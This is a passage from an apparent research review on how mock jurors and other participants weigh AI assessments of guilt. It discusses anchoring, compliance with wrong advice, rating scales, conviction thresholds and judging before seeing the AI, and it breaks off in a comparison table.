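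*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds a general model around this mistake. In the model, information overlap is the part of the AI's information that the person already has, and correlation neglect is treating the AI as independent despite that overlap. The benefit of AI advice is the value of what the AI adds, minus a penalty for using the advice badly. With little overlap, people gain from the advice even if they neglect the correlation. With moderate overlap, only a strong AI improves their decisions, and a weak one makes them worse. With large overlap, the penalty is so heavy that people do better without the advice however good the AI is, although a good enough AI might do better still by deciding alone.

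Even trained people seem to make this mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists did not perform better on average when they were given AI predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. The mock jurors may have made both errors. They adjusted their judgments less than they should have if the AI was independent, but more than they should have if it had only the same five statements.

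A second opinion can still be useful when both readers have the same file, because a competent second reader may catch a detail the first misread or a contradiction between two witnesses that the first overlooked. This matters in a thick file with conflicting evidence, but it hardly applies to five statements that Agudo and colleagues selected because they plainly pointed one way. If an AI reports a high probability of guilt after five such signs of innocence, it has either had access to other information or made a mistake, and participants couldn't tell which from what they saw on the screen.

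The mock jurors also had no information about the AI's error rate, so they had no stated grounds for a likelihood ratio of 2 or any other number. This supports the reply less than it seems to, because people can have a reasonable idea of an error rate without being told one. In the face experiment, the people who received no information about the AI guessed afterwards that it had been right 67 percent of the time, almost exactly the accuracy of the fictitious AI in the mock-jury experiments. Individual guesses varied widely, though, and we don't know what the mock jurors would have guessed. Telling people the error rate might not help much. Another group in the face experiment learned that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, and revised their answers in much the same way as the uninformed group.

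People may also expect an AI to err more in one direction. In several experiments in *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates* (English, Denison and Friedman, 2022), participants predicted that computer judges would reach guilty verdicts more often than human judges on the same limited evidence. Someone who expects this should discount "high" and take "low" more seriously. For example, if she thinks the AI reports "high" for 90 percent of guilty defendants but also for 60 percent of innocent ones, a wrong "high" should move her from 18.1 to about 25, and a wrong "low" from 79.8 to about 50. The shifts in Experiment 2 were nearly equal, so either the participants had no such expectation or they didn't use it.

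A separate legal reply holds even if the AI's opinion is informative. A judge or juror has to reach a verdict on the evidence in the case, which the defence can see and challenge. An AI's bare statement that guilt is highly probable gives the defence nothing to cross-examine. If the statement rests on the same witnesses, it adds no evidence, and if it rests on something else, the court should hear that evidence directly. A well-calibrated gambler might therefore be right to move from 18 to 28 where a juror would not. Participants in Experiment 2 were asked for an assessment based on the testimony, which is closer to the juror's role, but they were also offered the AI's support without being told how to use it.

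### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers would have to control what participants believe about the AI to find out whether they weigh its opinion as evidence, count the same evidence twice or drift towards the last answer they saw. Agudo and colleagues did not control those beliefs.

A new experiment could borrow the before-and-after design of Kovach and colleagues. Each participant would read a file, rate guilt from 0 to 100, see the AI's assessment and rate guilt again on the same scale. Experiment 2 can't provide these paired ratings because the judgment-first group answered on the three-level list after seeing the AI's assessment. The researchers would randomly assign participants to different descriptions of the AI. They would write both the hidden evidence and the visible statements so that each description is true of the invented cases.

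The explanations then predict different second ratings. The table shows these predictions for a person whose first rating is 20 and who sees "high". The anchoring column is based on an assumed shift of 12 percent, as in Experiment 2.

| What participants know about the AI | Weighs it correctly | Counts evidence twice | Anchors on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its answer is a random draw | 20 | 20 | 30 |
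| It has only the same statements, and is right in 75% of cases | about 20 | 43 | 30 |
| It has only other evidence, and is right in 75% of cases | 43 | 43 | 30 |
| It has only other evidence, and is right in 90% of cases | 69 | 69 | 30 |

The random draw is the cleanest test of anchoring, because nobody has a reason to adjust their judgment towards a random result. Comparing the second and third rows isolates double counting, because only the source of the AI's information differs. If ratings rise between the third and fourth rows, people are treating the AI's accuracy as a reason to adjust their judgment, even if they make other mistakes.

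The design would need some files that leave people's ratings near 50, to test whether correct advice helps more there. Every participant should see both right and wrong assessments of testimony that points to guilt and of testimony that points to innocence, so that everyone can be included in the main comparison. Writing down a first rating may change how people treat the AI, so some participants should give only the second rating, and another group should never see an AI.

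The answer may also differ from person to person. When Kovach and colleagues fitted their models to each participant separately, the one based on Bayes' rule fit 38 percent of participants best, a larger share than either of the other two, even though it fit the pooled data worst. Sorting mock jurors this way would require far more than nine files per person. Looking at a face and giving two ratings took about seven seconds, but reading five witness statements takes much longer, so researchers would probably have to shorten the files or spread them over several sessions.

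## What does a 0–100 scale show that a verdict or three options hide?

Marta, the mock juror whose guilt rating ended at 35 instead of 20, would presumably have acquitted at either number, so an experimenter who asked her only for a verdict would conclude that the AI had no effect on her. With the options "low", "medium" and "high", the AI would change her answer if she drew the line between "low" and "medium" at 30, but not if she drew it at 40. Only a 0–100 scale would reliably show the 15-point difference.

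| Format | Shifts it can detect | Usual statistics | Closest match in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty or not guilty | Those that cross a person's threshold for conviction | Percentages, chi-squared test | Criminal verdicts |
| Low, medium or high | Those that cross one of two boundaries | Percentages, chi-squared test, methods for ordered categories | Risk tools such as RisCanvi |
| 0 to 100 | Small shifts, and changes in how widely people differ | Averages, standard deviations, analysis of variance | None in ordinary court work |

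A study with a finer scale also needs fewer participants. If ratings follow a bell curve centered on the line between the two verdicts, recording only verdicts loses about 36 percent of the information about a small shift in ratings, and the study would need over 50 percent more participants to make up for it. The loss is greater when nearly everyone is on the same side of the line, as with one-sided case files.

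The three-level list's one advantage is that it makes compliance easy to count. No single number from 0 to 100 matches "high", so Agudo and colleagues could count compliance in Experiment 2 only because they kept the list for the confirm-or-modify step.

The number of options can also change what people decide. For a long time, Scottish juries could return a third verdict, "not proven", which acquits the defendant just as "not guilty" does. In *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions*, Jackson, Curley and colleagues (2024) pooled ten mock trials with 1,778 jurors. By their counts, 39 percent of jurors convicted when they had two verdicts to choose from, and 29 percent when they had three. Logically, the extra option should have made no difference, since a juror who finds a case unproven can already acquit. A middle option probably attracts some people who would otherwise have picked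 a side, though these figures don't carry over to Experiment 1, because "medium" is not an acquittal.

### Would the old scale bring the benefit back?

Correct advice had a detectable benefit in Experiment 1 but not in Experiment 2, which Agudo and colleagues attribute partly to the finer scale. This is odd, because a more sensitive measure should make a real effect easier to find. The scale could still have played a part if many people in Experiment 1 were close to the boundary of "medium". A small shift in judgment would then have turned a wrong answer into a right one and made the benefit look large.

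As a rough check, the table converts the ratings from Experiment 2 into three levels. This assumes that the ratings follow a bell curve with the reported averages and standard deviations, and that people would have called the bottom third of the scale "low" and the top third "high". The figures for Experiment 1's AI-right cases are the earlier per-case estimates.

| Accurate judgments per case | Judgment-first | AI-first | Difference |
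|---|---|---|---|
| AI-right, Experiment 1 | 59% | 79% | +20 points |
| AI-right, Experiment 2 in thirds | 81% | 89% | +8 points |
| AI-wrong, Experiment 1 | 66% | 37% | −29 points |
| AI-wrong, Experiment 2 in thirds | 82% | 58% | −24 points |

The coarser scale restores less than half of the benefit, so something else must have changed too. The most likely explanation is the change in the case files. Agudo and colleagues had removed the ambiguous statements, and people judging alone made fewer mistakes for a correct AI to prevent. But they also tripled the number of cases, wrote new ones, recruited people from more countries and stopped putting the AI's error last. Comparing the two experiments doesn't separate the effects of these changes. To isolate the effect of the scale, researchers would have to give everyone the same files and randomly assign the response format.

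### How sure is sure enough to convict?

A rating implies a verdict only if one knows how sure the person has to be before convicting. Legal scholars usually put "beyond reasonable doubt" at about 90 percent, a figure they derive loosely from Blackstone's ratio. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, then convicting at a probability of guilt *p* does less expected harm than acquitting when

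$$10(1-p) < p, \qquad p > \tfrac{10}{11} \approx 0.91$$

Laypeople seem to accept a lower threshold. In *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains*, Hartsough, Ginther and colleagues (2025) inferred the threshold from people's decisions instead of asking them to name it. In one experiment, 5,468 people each read a short scenario about a crime or another matter, such as medicine or finance, and made one yes-or-no decision. The strength of the evidence varied from 20 to 100 percent. Participants also estimated that strength, and the researchers took the threshold to be the estimated strength at which half of them said yes. For crimes judged under a reasonable-doubt instruction, it was 82.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 79.1 to 85.7). Without any instruction, it was 55.1 percent.

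The threshold also varies with the person and the charge. *Beyond a reasonable doubt* (2026), a study of 220 laypeople, found that the concept was vague and meant different things to different participants. Lundrigan, Dhami and Mueller-Johnson (2018) describe research in which mock jurors raised their threshold for murder charges. A rating of 80 might therefore lead to a conviction in Agudo and colleagues' trespassing case but an acquittal in their homicide case.

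The wording of the instruction also matters, though it is hard to say how much. Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson, in *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, tested two definitions from American courts on staff at a British pharmaceutical company. One defined the standard as proof that would make a reasonable person willing to act in important matters, and participants put it at 89 percent on average. The other referred to a doubt that would make such a person hesitate, and the average was 40 percent. However, the second group was asked how much doubt would make them hesitate to find someone guilty, so some may have meant 40 percent doubt, which leaves 60 percent certainty of guilt. When participants instead rated how well each percentage fitted the phrase, the best-fitting values averaged 95 percent for the first definition and 79 percent for the second.

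Mock jurors who give both a rating and a verdict may convict on much weaker belief. In *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence*, 484 Canadian students read a transcript of a rape trial, rated the defendant's guilt from 0 to 100 and then chose a verdict. The ratings averaged about 62, and roughly 59 percent of the students voted guilty. If the ratings followed a bell curve and every student voted guilty above the same rating, that rating would have been about 57. Part of the gap between 57 and 82.6 may come from the scale, which ran from "not guilty" to "guilty" with no mention of probability.

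### The same shift at different thresholds

The effect of a wrong AI assessment depends heavily on these thresholds. For the cases in Experiment 2 where the AI was wrong, the next table estimates how many people's ratings would be above each threshold, again assuming a bell curve with the reported averages and standard deviations.

| Threshold | Innocence testimony, judgment-first | Innocence testimony, AI-first | Guilt testimony, judgment-first | Guilt testimony, AI-first |
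|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 17% | 97% | 84% |
| 57 | 1% | 10% | 93% | 74% |
| 83 | under 1% | 1% | 42% | 28% |
| 90 | under 1% | under 1% | 26% | 18% |

If people convicted whenever they thought guilt more likely than not, the AI's errors would raise convictions of apparently innocent defendants from about 2 to 17 percent. With a threshold of 90, almost nobody would convict these defendants, with or without the AI. The errors would then mainly help apparently guilty defendants, whose conviction rate would fall from about 26 to 18 percent. So a high standard of proof can protect an apparently innocent defendant even when the AI has moved people's ratings by 10 points. It would offer less protection in a close case, where ratings start nearer the threshold.

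The percentages are rough because they assume a bell curve, which doesn't fit a scale that stops at 0 and 100. For innocence testimony, the judgment-first group had an average of 18.1 and a standard deviation of 15.2, so a bell curve puts 12 percent of its ratings below zero. A beta distribution, which stays within the scale, puts 4 and 19 percent of the two groups' ratings for innocence testimony above 50, instead of 2 and 17 percent. For guilt testimony, it puts 32 and 21 percent above 90, instead of 26 and 18 percent. The standard deviations also describe each person's average over her cases of one kind, usually one or two. Single ratings vary more, so more of them would be above 50 or 90 than these figures suggest. Counting the actual ratings would give the exact percentages.

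### Who moved?

Among people who read innocence testimony, the standard deviation rose from 15.2 to 22.5, probably because some moved far while others hardly moved. If everyone had moved by 10 points, it would have stayed at 15.2. If everyone had moved 12 percent of the way towards the AI's end of the scale, it would have shrunk to about 13.4. The 12 percent rule therefore describes individuals poorly, even though it fitted the averages well.

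Suppose that a share *q* of people moved by *d* points and the rest ignored the AI, whatever their starting point. Matching the average and the standard deviation for innocence testimony then requires

$$qd = 10.1, \qquad q(1-q)d^2 = 22.5^2 - 15.2^2 \approx 275$$

which gives *q* ≈ 0.27 and *d* ≈ 37. The same calculation for guilt testimony gives 0.29 and 31. So the results look like those of a group in which about seven in ten people ignored the wrong assessment and the others moved 30 to 40 points, to around the middle of the scale. That would fit the "medium" answers that probably made up most of the misses in Experiment 1. Other mixtures would fit too, such as a few people who went all the way to the AI's answer and a larger number who moved slightly.

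### When belief and verdict part

Knowing everyone's threshold still wouldn't make ratings a reliable guide to verdicts, because people care about the kind of evidence as well as its strength. In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells showed this with an invented case in which a bus had killed a woman's dog. Some participants learned that the Blue Bus Company ran 80 percent of the buses in the area. Others learned that a witness who was right 80 percent of the time had identified a blue bus. As English and colleagues recount, both groups thought it about equally likely that a blue bus was responsible, but those who had heard about the witness were much more willing to find the company guilty. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé call this the Wells effect in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (1999). English and colleagues found a weaker version in their own experiments, which mostly asked people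 to predict a judge's verdict.

People may see an AI assessment as more like the bus statistic than the witness. A mock juror could raise her guilt rating after reading "high probability of guilt" but still refuse to convict on that basis. Ratings would then overstate the AI's effect on verdicts. If she instead sees the AI as a kind of expert witness, ratings might not overstate that effect.

Mock jurors sometimes say during deliberation that they believe a defendant is guilty, even though they acquit. In *3D-printed models in the courtroom* (Fawcett, Ball and colleagues, 2025), 13 students in four small juries read a murder trial and examined a printed model of the victim's skull. Ten of them said they believed the defendant was guilty, yet two of the four juries acquitted her. In one of these, all three members thought she had done it, and one remarked that they had gone against their "natural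 instincts". In the other, three of the four members thought she was not guilty, and the fourth thought she probably did it but saw too little evidence to convict. Belief and verdict therefore differed for only four jurors, which is enough to show that this happens but not how often.

Guilt ratings can show a significant effect when verdicts don't, even if the two effects are similar in size. When the transcript in *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence* mentioned an earlier sexual relationship between the complainant and the defendant, the average guilt rating fell from 66.0 to 59.3, a significant difference (*p* = 0.003). Guilty verdicts fell from 64 to 55 percent, which was not significant (*p* = 0.07). In standard deviations, the two effects were similar, at roughly 0.27 for the ratings and 0.21 for the verdicts. The paper suggests that the high standard of proof may have shielded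 the verdicts from prejudice, but the simpler explanation is that yes-or-no answers contain less information.

### What a study should record

Experiments on AI assessments of guilt should ask for both a 0–100 rating and a verdict. Sometimes the two give largely the same results, as they did in a study of expert witnesses by Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), *The Message or the Messenger*, which collected both and reported only the verdicts. But researchers can't know this in advance, and an extra question takes a few seconds. Since giving a number first may influence the verdict, they should vary the order and ask some participants for a verdict alone.

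Each participant should also state, at the end, how probable guilt would have to be for her to convict. Giving everyone a numerical threshold at the start would make verdicts easier to interpret. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* reviews research in which stricter standards reduced verdicts for plaintiffs when the definitions included numbers, but definitions in words alone did not have the intended effect. However, courts in the United States and in England and Wales have firmly opposed defining the standard numerically, so an experiment meant to resemble a trial should use a court's own wording.

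The wording of the jury instruction has to be the same for every group, because it can change ratings as well as verdicts. In *The effect of jury instructions on verdict thresholds and guilt perception*, a simulation with 896 Americans, mentioning a "real possibility" of innocence in the instruction made participants more confident of guilt.

Researchers should publish the distribution of ratings in each group, not just the average, because many small shifts and a few complete changes of mind can produce the same average but would have very different effects on verdicts.

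## Few participants followed the wrong AI, so why did their decisions suffer?

In Experiment 1, only 25 of the 150 participants (16.7 percent) followed the AI when it was wrong. By this measure there was little automation bias, especially compared with prison officials in Catalonia, who reportedly disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2 percent of the time. Agudo and colleagues suggest that participants noticed that the AI contradicted the witnesses.

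Noticing it did not lead most of them to the answer the witnesses supported. At the same confirm-or-modify step, only 26 of the 76 people in the AI-first group (34.2 percent) and 32 of the 74 in the judgment-first group (43.2 percent) chose that answer. This difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.256), as could the difference in compliance (15 people in the AI-first group and 10 in the judgment-first group).

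### The people who chose neither side

In the AI-wrong case, the AI had taken one end of the three-level list and the testimony supported the other, so anyone who chose neither must have chosen "medium". Agudo and colleagues don't report how many did, but subtraction gives the numbers for the AI-first and judgment-first groups:

$$76 - 15 - 26 = 35, \qquad 74 - 10 - 32 = 32$$

In total, 67 people chose "medium", more than two and a half times as many as complied.

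A third of the judgment-first group missed the right answer before seeing the AI's assessment. At that rate, about 26 people in the AI-first group would have missed it unaided, but 50 missed it after seeing the wrong assessment. The assessment therefore led about 24 more people to miss the right answer, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 36. Compliance can account for at most 15 of the 24, and only if all 15 people who complied would otherwise have been right.

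The totals don't show how individual people moved. If nearly all the wrong answers given without the AI were "medium", the wrong assessment raised the number of "medium" answers from about 26 to 35 and the number matching the AI's answer from almost none to 15. Perhaps 15 people switched from the right answer at one end of the list to the AI's answer at the other, and nine switched from the right answer to "medium". Or perhaps many people moved a single step, some from the right answer to "medium" and others from "medium" to the AI's answer. The second explanation fits better with the modest average shifts in Experiment 2.

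The Modify button may also have encouraged people to choose "medium". They used it to change the AI's assessment, and the smallest change from "high" is to "medium". Someone who thought the AI had overstated the case could choose "medium" without considering what she would have answered on her own.

In a lie-detection experiment, Loconte and colleagues also found that people's adjustments to an AI's judgments either made those judgments less accurate or made no difference. People departed more from the AI's judgments when it seemed more confident.

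### What "medium" means for a verdict

A criminal court can't find someone moderately guilty. *Presumption of Innocence*, a chapter of a European Union directive on criminal trials, requires member states to ensure that the accused gets the benefit of any doubt about guilt. A juror who still rates guilt as "medium" should therefore acquit.

Under that rule, moving from "low" to "medium" is harmless when the witnesses point to innocence, because the mock juror still acquits. When the witnesses point to guilt, moving from "high" to "medium" turns a likely conviction into an acquittal. Suppose the AI-first group's answers were divided the same way for both kinds of testimony, and everyone who chose "high" would convict. Then 20 percent of the group would convict an apparently innocent defendant, and 66 percent would acquit an apparently guilty one. Some of those acquittals would have happened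 without the AI, but the 20 percent compliance rate would not show how many the AI caused.

People may not apply the rule so neatly. The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* tested the effect of a middle option by showing filmed trials to 863 mock jurors in 64 juries, only some of which could return a "not proven" verdict. The researchers designed the evidence to be finely balanced. The table gives the verdicts individual jurors favoured before discussion.

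| Verdicts available | Guilty | Not guilty | Not proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 38% | 62% | – |
| Three | 28% | 23% | 50% |

The middle option drew about 39 percentage points from "not guilty" and 10 from "guilty", so roughly one in five people who chose it would have convicted with only two verdicts available. If the same were true of "medium", about seven of the 35 people in the AI-first group would convict when forced to choose. The comparison is loose because "medium" was not an acquittal.

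*Informing reform* (Curley, Munro and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier experiments, which also found that "not proven" mainly replaced "not guilty". Jurors in one experiment seemed to use it to mean that the evidence was too weak to convict but that they didn't think the defendant was innocent. Scotland abolished the verdict for new trials from 1 January 2026. One reason the justice secretary, Angela Constance, gave in the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* was the stigma it can leave on the accused. A shift from "not guilty" to "not proven" can therefore matter to a defendant, even though both verdicts are acquittals.

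### At least once, or all three times

In Experiment 2, Agudo and colleagues counted participants as compliant if they complied with the AI in at least one of their three cases where it was wrong, and as accurate only if they were accurate in all three. In the AI-first group, 32 of 132 people were compliant (24.2 percent) and 39 were accurate (29.5 percent). In the judgment-first group, 27 of 128 were compliant (21.1 percent) and 40 were accurate (31.3 percent). Neither difference between the groups was significant.

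Next to the figures from Experiment 1, these suggest that compliance rose and accuracy fell. The opposite is probably true, because three cases give a person three chances to comply and three chances to make a mistake. Let *c* be the chance of complying in a single case and *a* the chance of being accurate. If the cases are independent, the AI-first group's figures give

$$1 - (1-c)^3 = 0.242, \qquad c \approx 0.088$$

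$$a^3 = 0.295, \qquad a \approx 0.67$$

The same calculation for the judgment-first group gives about 7.6 percent compliance and 68 percent accuracy. The remaining answers must again be "medium". Calculating the figures this way makes the two experiments comparable, though the columns for Experiment 2 don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Answer in an AI-wrong case | Exp. 1, AI-first | Exp. 1, judgment-first | Exp. 2, AI-first | Exp. 2, judgment-first |
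|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the AI | 20% | 14% | about 9% | about 8% |
| "Medium" | 46% | 43% | about 25% | about 25% |
| Supported by the testimony | 34% | 43% | about 67% | about 68% |

The improvement fits with the files being clearer in Experiment 2. Agudo and colleagues write that more ambiguous testimony would probably have increased compliance, and the table is consistent with that.

Like the converted rates for the AI-right cases in Experiment 1, the figures for Experiment 2 are probably too favourable, because people differ. If the chances of being accurate in a single case were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across a group, a quarter of its members would be accurate in all three cases. The formula would then put the average chance at 63 percent, when it is actually 50 percent. Differences between people would also put the true compliance rate above 8 or 9 percent. In the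 AI-first group, it could in theory be anywhere from about 8 percent, if everyone who complied did so exactly once, to 24 percent, if the same people complied every time.

Even on the favourable figures, compliance doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy. With Experiment 2's guilt ratings roughly converted into three levels, unaided accuracy was 82 percent per case. It fell 15 points, to about 67 percent, when participants saw the wrong assessment, but the compliance rate was 9 percent.

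### When a wrong AI removes doubt

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found what looks like the reverse in another set of experiments, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that online texts rarely mention, so that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always answer wrongly. Participants could always decline to answer, and the researchers counted blanks and random typing as declining too.

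Some participants had no AI. In the first four experiments, the others could ask for the AI's answer to each question, and in the last one the answer appeared automatically. Experiments 2 to 4 also varied whether money was at stake. If it was, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions participants declined and the share they answered correctly, where Marcoccia and colleagues report it.

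| Experiment | People | Money at stake | Declined: no AI / AI | Correct: no AI / AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | no | 36% / 6% | – |
| 1b | 310 | no | 44% / 3% | – |
| 2 | 812 | no | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| | | yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| 3 | 843 | no | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| | | yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| 4 | 853 | no | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| | | yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers and made people much more confident. In Experiment 2, when no money was at stake, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

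Playing for money helped a little. Participants asked the AI less often and were right more often, but they still declined far fewer questions than people without the AI. At the rates in Experiment 3, over the six questions, a participant playing for money would lose about 3 cents without the AI and about 36 cents with it.

### Why doubt grew in one experiment and vanished in the other

The simplest explanation is that the participants differed in whether they already had a view when they saw the AI's answer. Most people have no idea what colour the turtle is, so an AI's answer fills a gap. The mock jurors had just read five or seven statements that pointed the same way, so the AI's answer conflicted with a view they already held.

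The same shift towards the AI's answer can make one juror less certain and another more certain. Marta's guilt rating moved from 20 to 35 after the AI wrongly reported "high". If "medium" covers the middle third of the scale, she went from "low" to "medium" and became less certain. A mock juror who started at 60 and moved by the same 15 points would go from "medium" to "high" and become more certain.

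However, this doesn't fully explain the film experiments. The share of correct answers fell from 27.5 to 9.2 percent across the groups without money at stake, so the AI must also have led some people away from correct answers they would otherwise have given. If disagreement simply created doubt, those people should have declined more often. Perhaps many of their correct answers would have been hesitant guesses, as the low confidence of people without the AI suggests.

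The response options probably mattered as well. Mock jurors could choose "medium" as a compromise between the AI and the witnesses, because it lies between "low" and "high". The choice between a scooter and a Toyota allowed no such compromise, even with "I don't know" as an option. Mock jurors may also have used "medium" to avoid judging. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes an experiment in which most participants rated an employee's refusal to help a selfish colleague as close to neutral, which the researchers interpreted as withholding judgment.

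Whether people asked for the advice doesn't seem to matter much. The mock jurors saw the AI's assessment without asking, but so did the participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' last experiment, and they hardly ever declined either.

Studies of other tasks have found both reactions. *What's the Difference?* (2026) found that when an AI contradicted people's diagnoses of their own symptoms, some became less confident, while others switched to the AI's diagnosis and were about as sure of it as they had been of their own. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants predicted reoffending with advice from a panel of AIs. Their average confidence rose from 3.66 to 4.06 when the panel was unanimous and fell from 3.69 to 3.46 when it was divided. People's doubts seem to ease when they get a single unopposed answer and grow when sources conflict, as the AI and the witnesses do for a mock juror.

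If so, the low compliance in Agudo and colleagues' experiments may not apply to case files with thin or evenly balanced evidence. A mock juror with no clear view of her own might confidently adopt the AI's error, as the film participants did. Nobody has tested this by giving mock jurors such files, a wrong AI and the option of saying that they can't tell. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that their AI was almost always wrong, so we don't know whether doubt would disappear as much with an AI that is usually right.

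### What to count

A study of wrong AI assessments needs to measure compliance, accuracy, the size of the shift and the use of the middle option. For a three-level list, the plainest way to report most of this is to give the number of people who chose each level in each case where the AI was wrong, separately for testimony that points to guilt and testimony that points to innocence. Readers could then work out any "at least once" or "all three" figure. A comparison group without an AI would show how many of the "medium" answers the AI caused.

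Researchers should also offer "medium probability of guilt" and "I can't tell" as separate answers. A person who thinks the evidence is evenly balanced differs from one who doesn't know what to make of it, and the film experiments suggest that an AI may affect the second person more.

The paired ratings that measure the shift should cover correct assessments as well as wrong ones, because people can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) summarises research in which people gave their own judgment too much weight and fell furthest short of the best possible performance when their advisers were best.

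*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment with dermatologists that counted the two kinds of mistake separately. When the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10 percent). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86 percent). The 10 percent figure suggests that they mostly ignored the AI, so the 86 percent figure is weak evidence that they supervised it well.

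## Does judging the case first protect people from a wrong AI?

One way to protect people from a wrong AI is to have them judge the case before they see its assessment. Agudo and colleagues expected this to help for two reasons. An anchor affects an estimate only if it comes first, so the AI's assessment can't distort a judgment that a person has already recorded. Committing to an answer may also make people think more analytically about the file. Researchers call a step meant to prompt such thinking a cognitive forcing function. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick, intuitive decisions. Other versions make people wait for the AI's answer or let them choose whether to see it, according to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI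 Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024).

The argument about anchoring covers only the first judgment, though. A mock juror still has to decide whether to change her mind if the AI then contradicts her. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025), which models how people combine their own judgment with an AI's, assumes that anchoring occurs only when people see the AI's recommendation first. If anchoring caused most of the harm from a wrong AI, that harm should be much smaller when jurors judge the case first.

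### What happened to the first judgments

In Experiment 1, the judgment-first group's accuracy fell from 66.2 percent before people saw the AI's wrong assessment to 43.2 percent afterwards. At least 17 people therefore gave up a right answer, more than a third of those who had started with one. At least seven of them must have moved to "medium", because only ten people in the group ended on the AI's answer.

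That left the group that judged first only 9 points above the AI-first group at the same confirm-or-modify step. The 95 percent confidence interval for this gap runs from about −7 to 25 points, so judging first may have helped a lot or not at all.

The largest plausible benefit is smaller in Experiment 2. After the wrong assessments, the groups differed by only about 1 point per case, with an interval from roughly −7 to 10. People answered on a different scale the second time, so the results don't directly show how far their accuracy fell.

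Judging the case first protected people's initial judgments from a wrong AI, but there is little sign that it protected their final decisions. If the process ends with a person's response to the AI, a good initial judgment helps only if the person sticks to it or someone else looks at it.

Both groups read the witness statements before they saw the AI's assessment, so people in the AI-first group may already have formed a view. The groups differed only in whether they had recorded a view before seeing the assessment. The results may therefore not apply to an official who sees a score before opening the file, a situation neither experiment tested.

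Even people who had already judged the case had to confirm or modify the AI's assessment rather than their own. Someone who had answered "low" and then saw the AI's "high" had to click Modify and choose "low" again to keep her answer. Letting people confirm or modify their own answers instead might have protected more of the correct ones.

### Why the idea looked promising

Earlier research on risk assessment suggested that judging first might protect people from a wrong AI. In 2019, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, showed them a computer program's prediction and let them answer again. Agudo and colleagues report that participants changed their predictions in only a minority of cases, and suspect that judging first was one reason. But the participants knew that the program was right only 68 percent of the time, and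 those who already agreed with it had no reason to change.

Green and Chen's experiment from the same year varied whether and when participants saw an algorithm's assessment. Participants estimated, from 0 to 100, the probability that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who answered both before and after seeing the assessment were more accurate than those who saw it first and those who never saw it. But this result is about overall accuracy, so these participants may have done better because they used the algorithm's correct assessments well, without being any safer from its wrong ones.

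*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) made the term "cognitive forcing" common in research on AI advice. Its 199 participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and choose a replacement. Three forcing designs, including one in which people decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. According to Agudo and colleagues, those who decided first did better when the AI was wrong and followed it less, but no group avoided its errors completely.

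### Newer experiments disagree

The clearest support for judging first comes from teacher training. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to judge first, see the AI's recommendation first or work without AI. The main analysis includes 218 of them. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched an expert panel's. One scenario described a pupil who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished her work. The misleading recommendation was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that her silence showed a lack of engagement.

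Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. For these, the trainees who judged first gave a correct final answer 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.3 percent for those who saw the AI first. Trainees who judged first copied the misleading recommendation completely in 25.8 percent of cases, compared with 46.8 percent for those who saw the AI first. Trainees who saw the AI first were significantly less accurate than trainees who had no AI, while the accuracy of those who judged first was not significantly different from that of the no-AI group.

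With good recommendations, the two groups were about equally accurate (65.2 and 66.2 percent). Judging first could still reduce accuracy here, because people who have committed to an answer may be slower to accept a correction. Yan's confidence interval runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 3.

A face-matching experiment found the opposite when the AI was wrong. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. In one condition, an AI's answer appeared with the photographs. In another, participants answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 92.5 percent of the time.

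The table compares the three experiments on the cases where the AI was wrong. "Right answers lost" is the share of all judgment-first answers that changed from right to wrong after people saw the AI's answer. The face-matching figures follow from the percentages Kokje and colleagues report.

| Experiment | Right answers lost | Final accuracy, judged first | Final accuracy, AI shown first or at once |
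|---|---|---|---|
| Agudo and colleagues, Experiment 1 | at least 23% | 43% | 34% |
| Yan | 10% | 54% | 37% |
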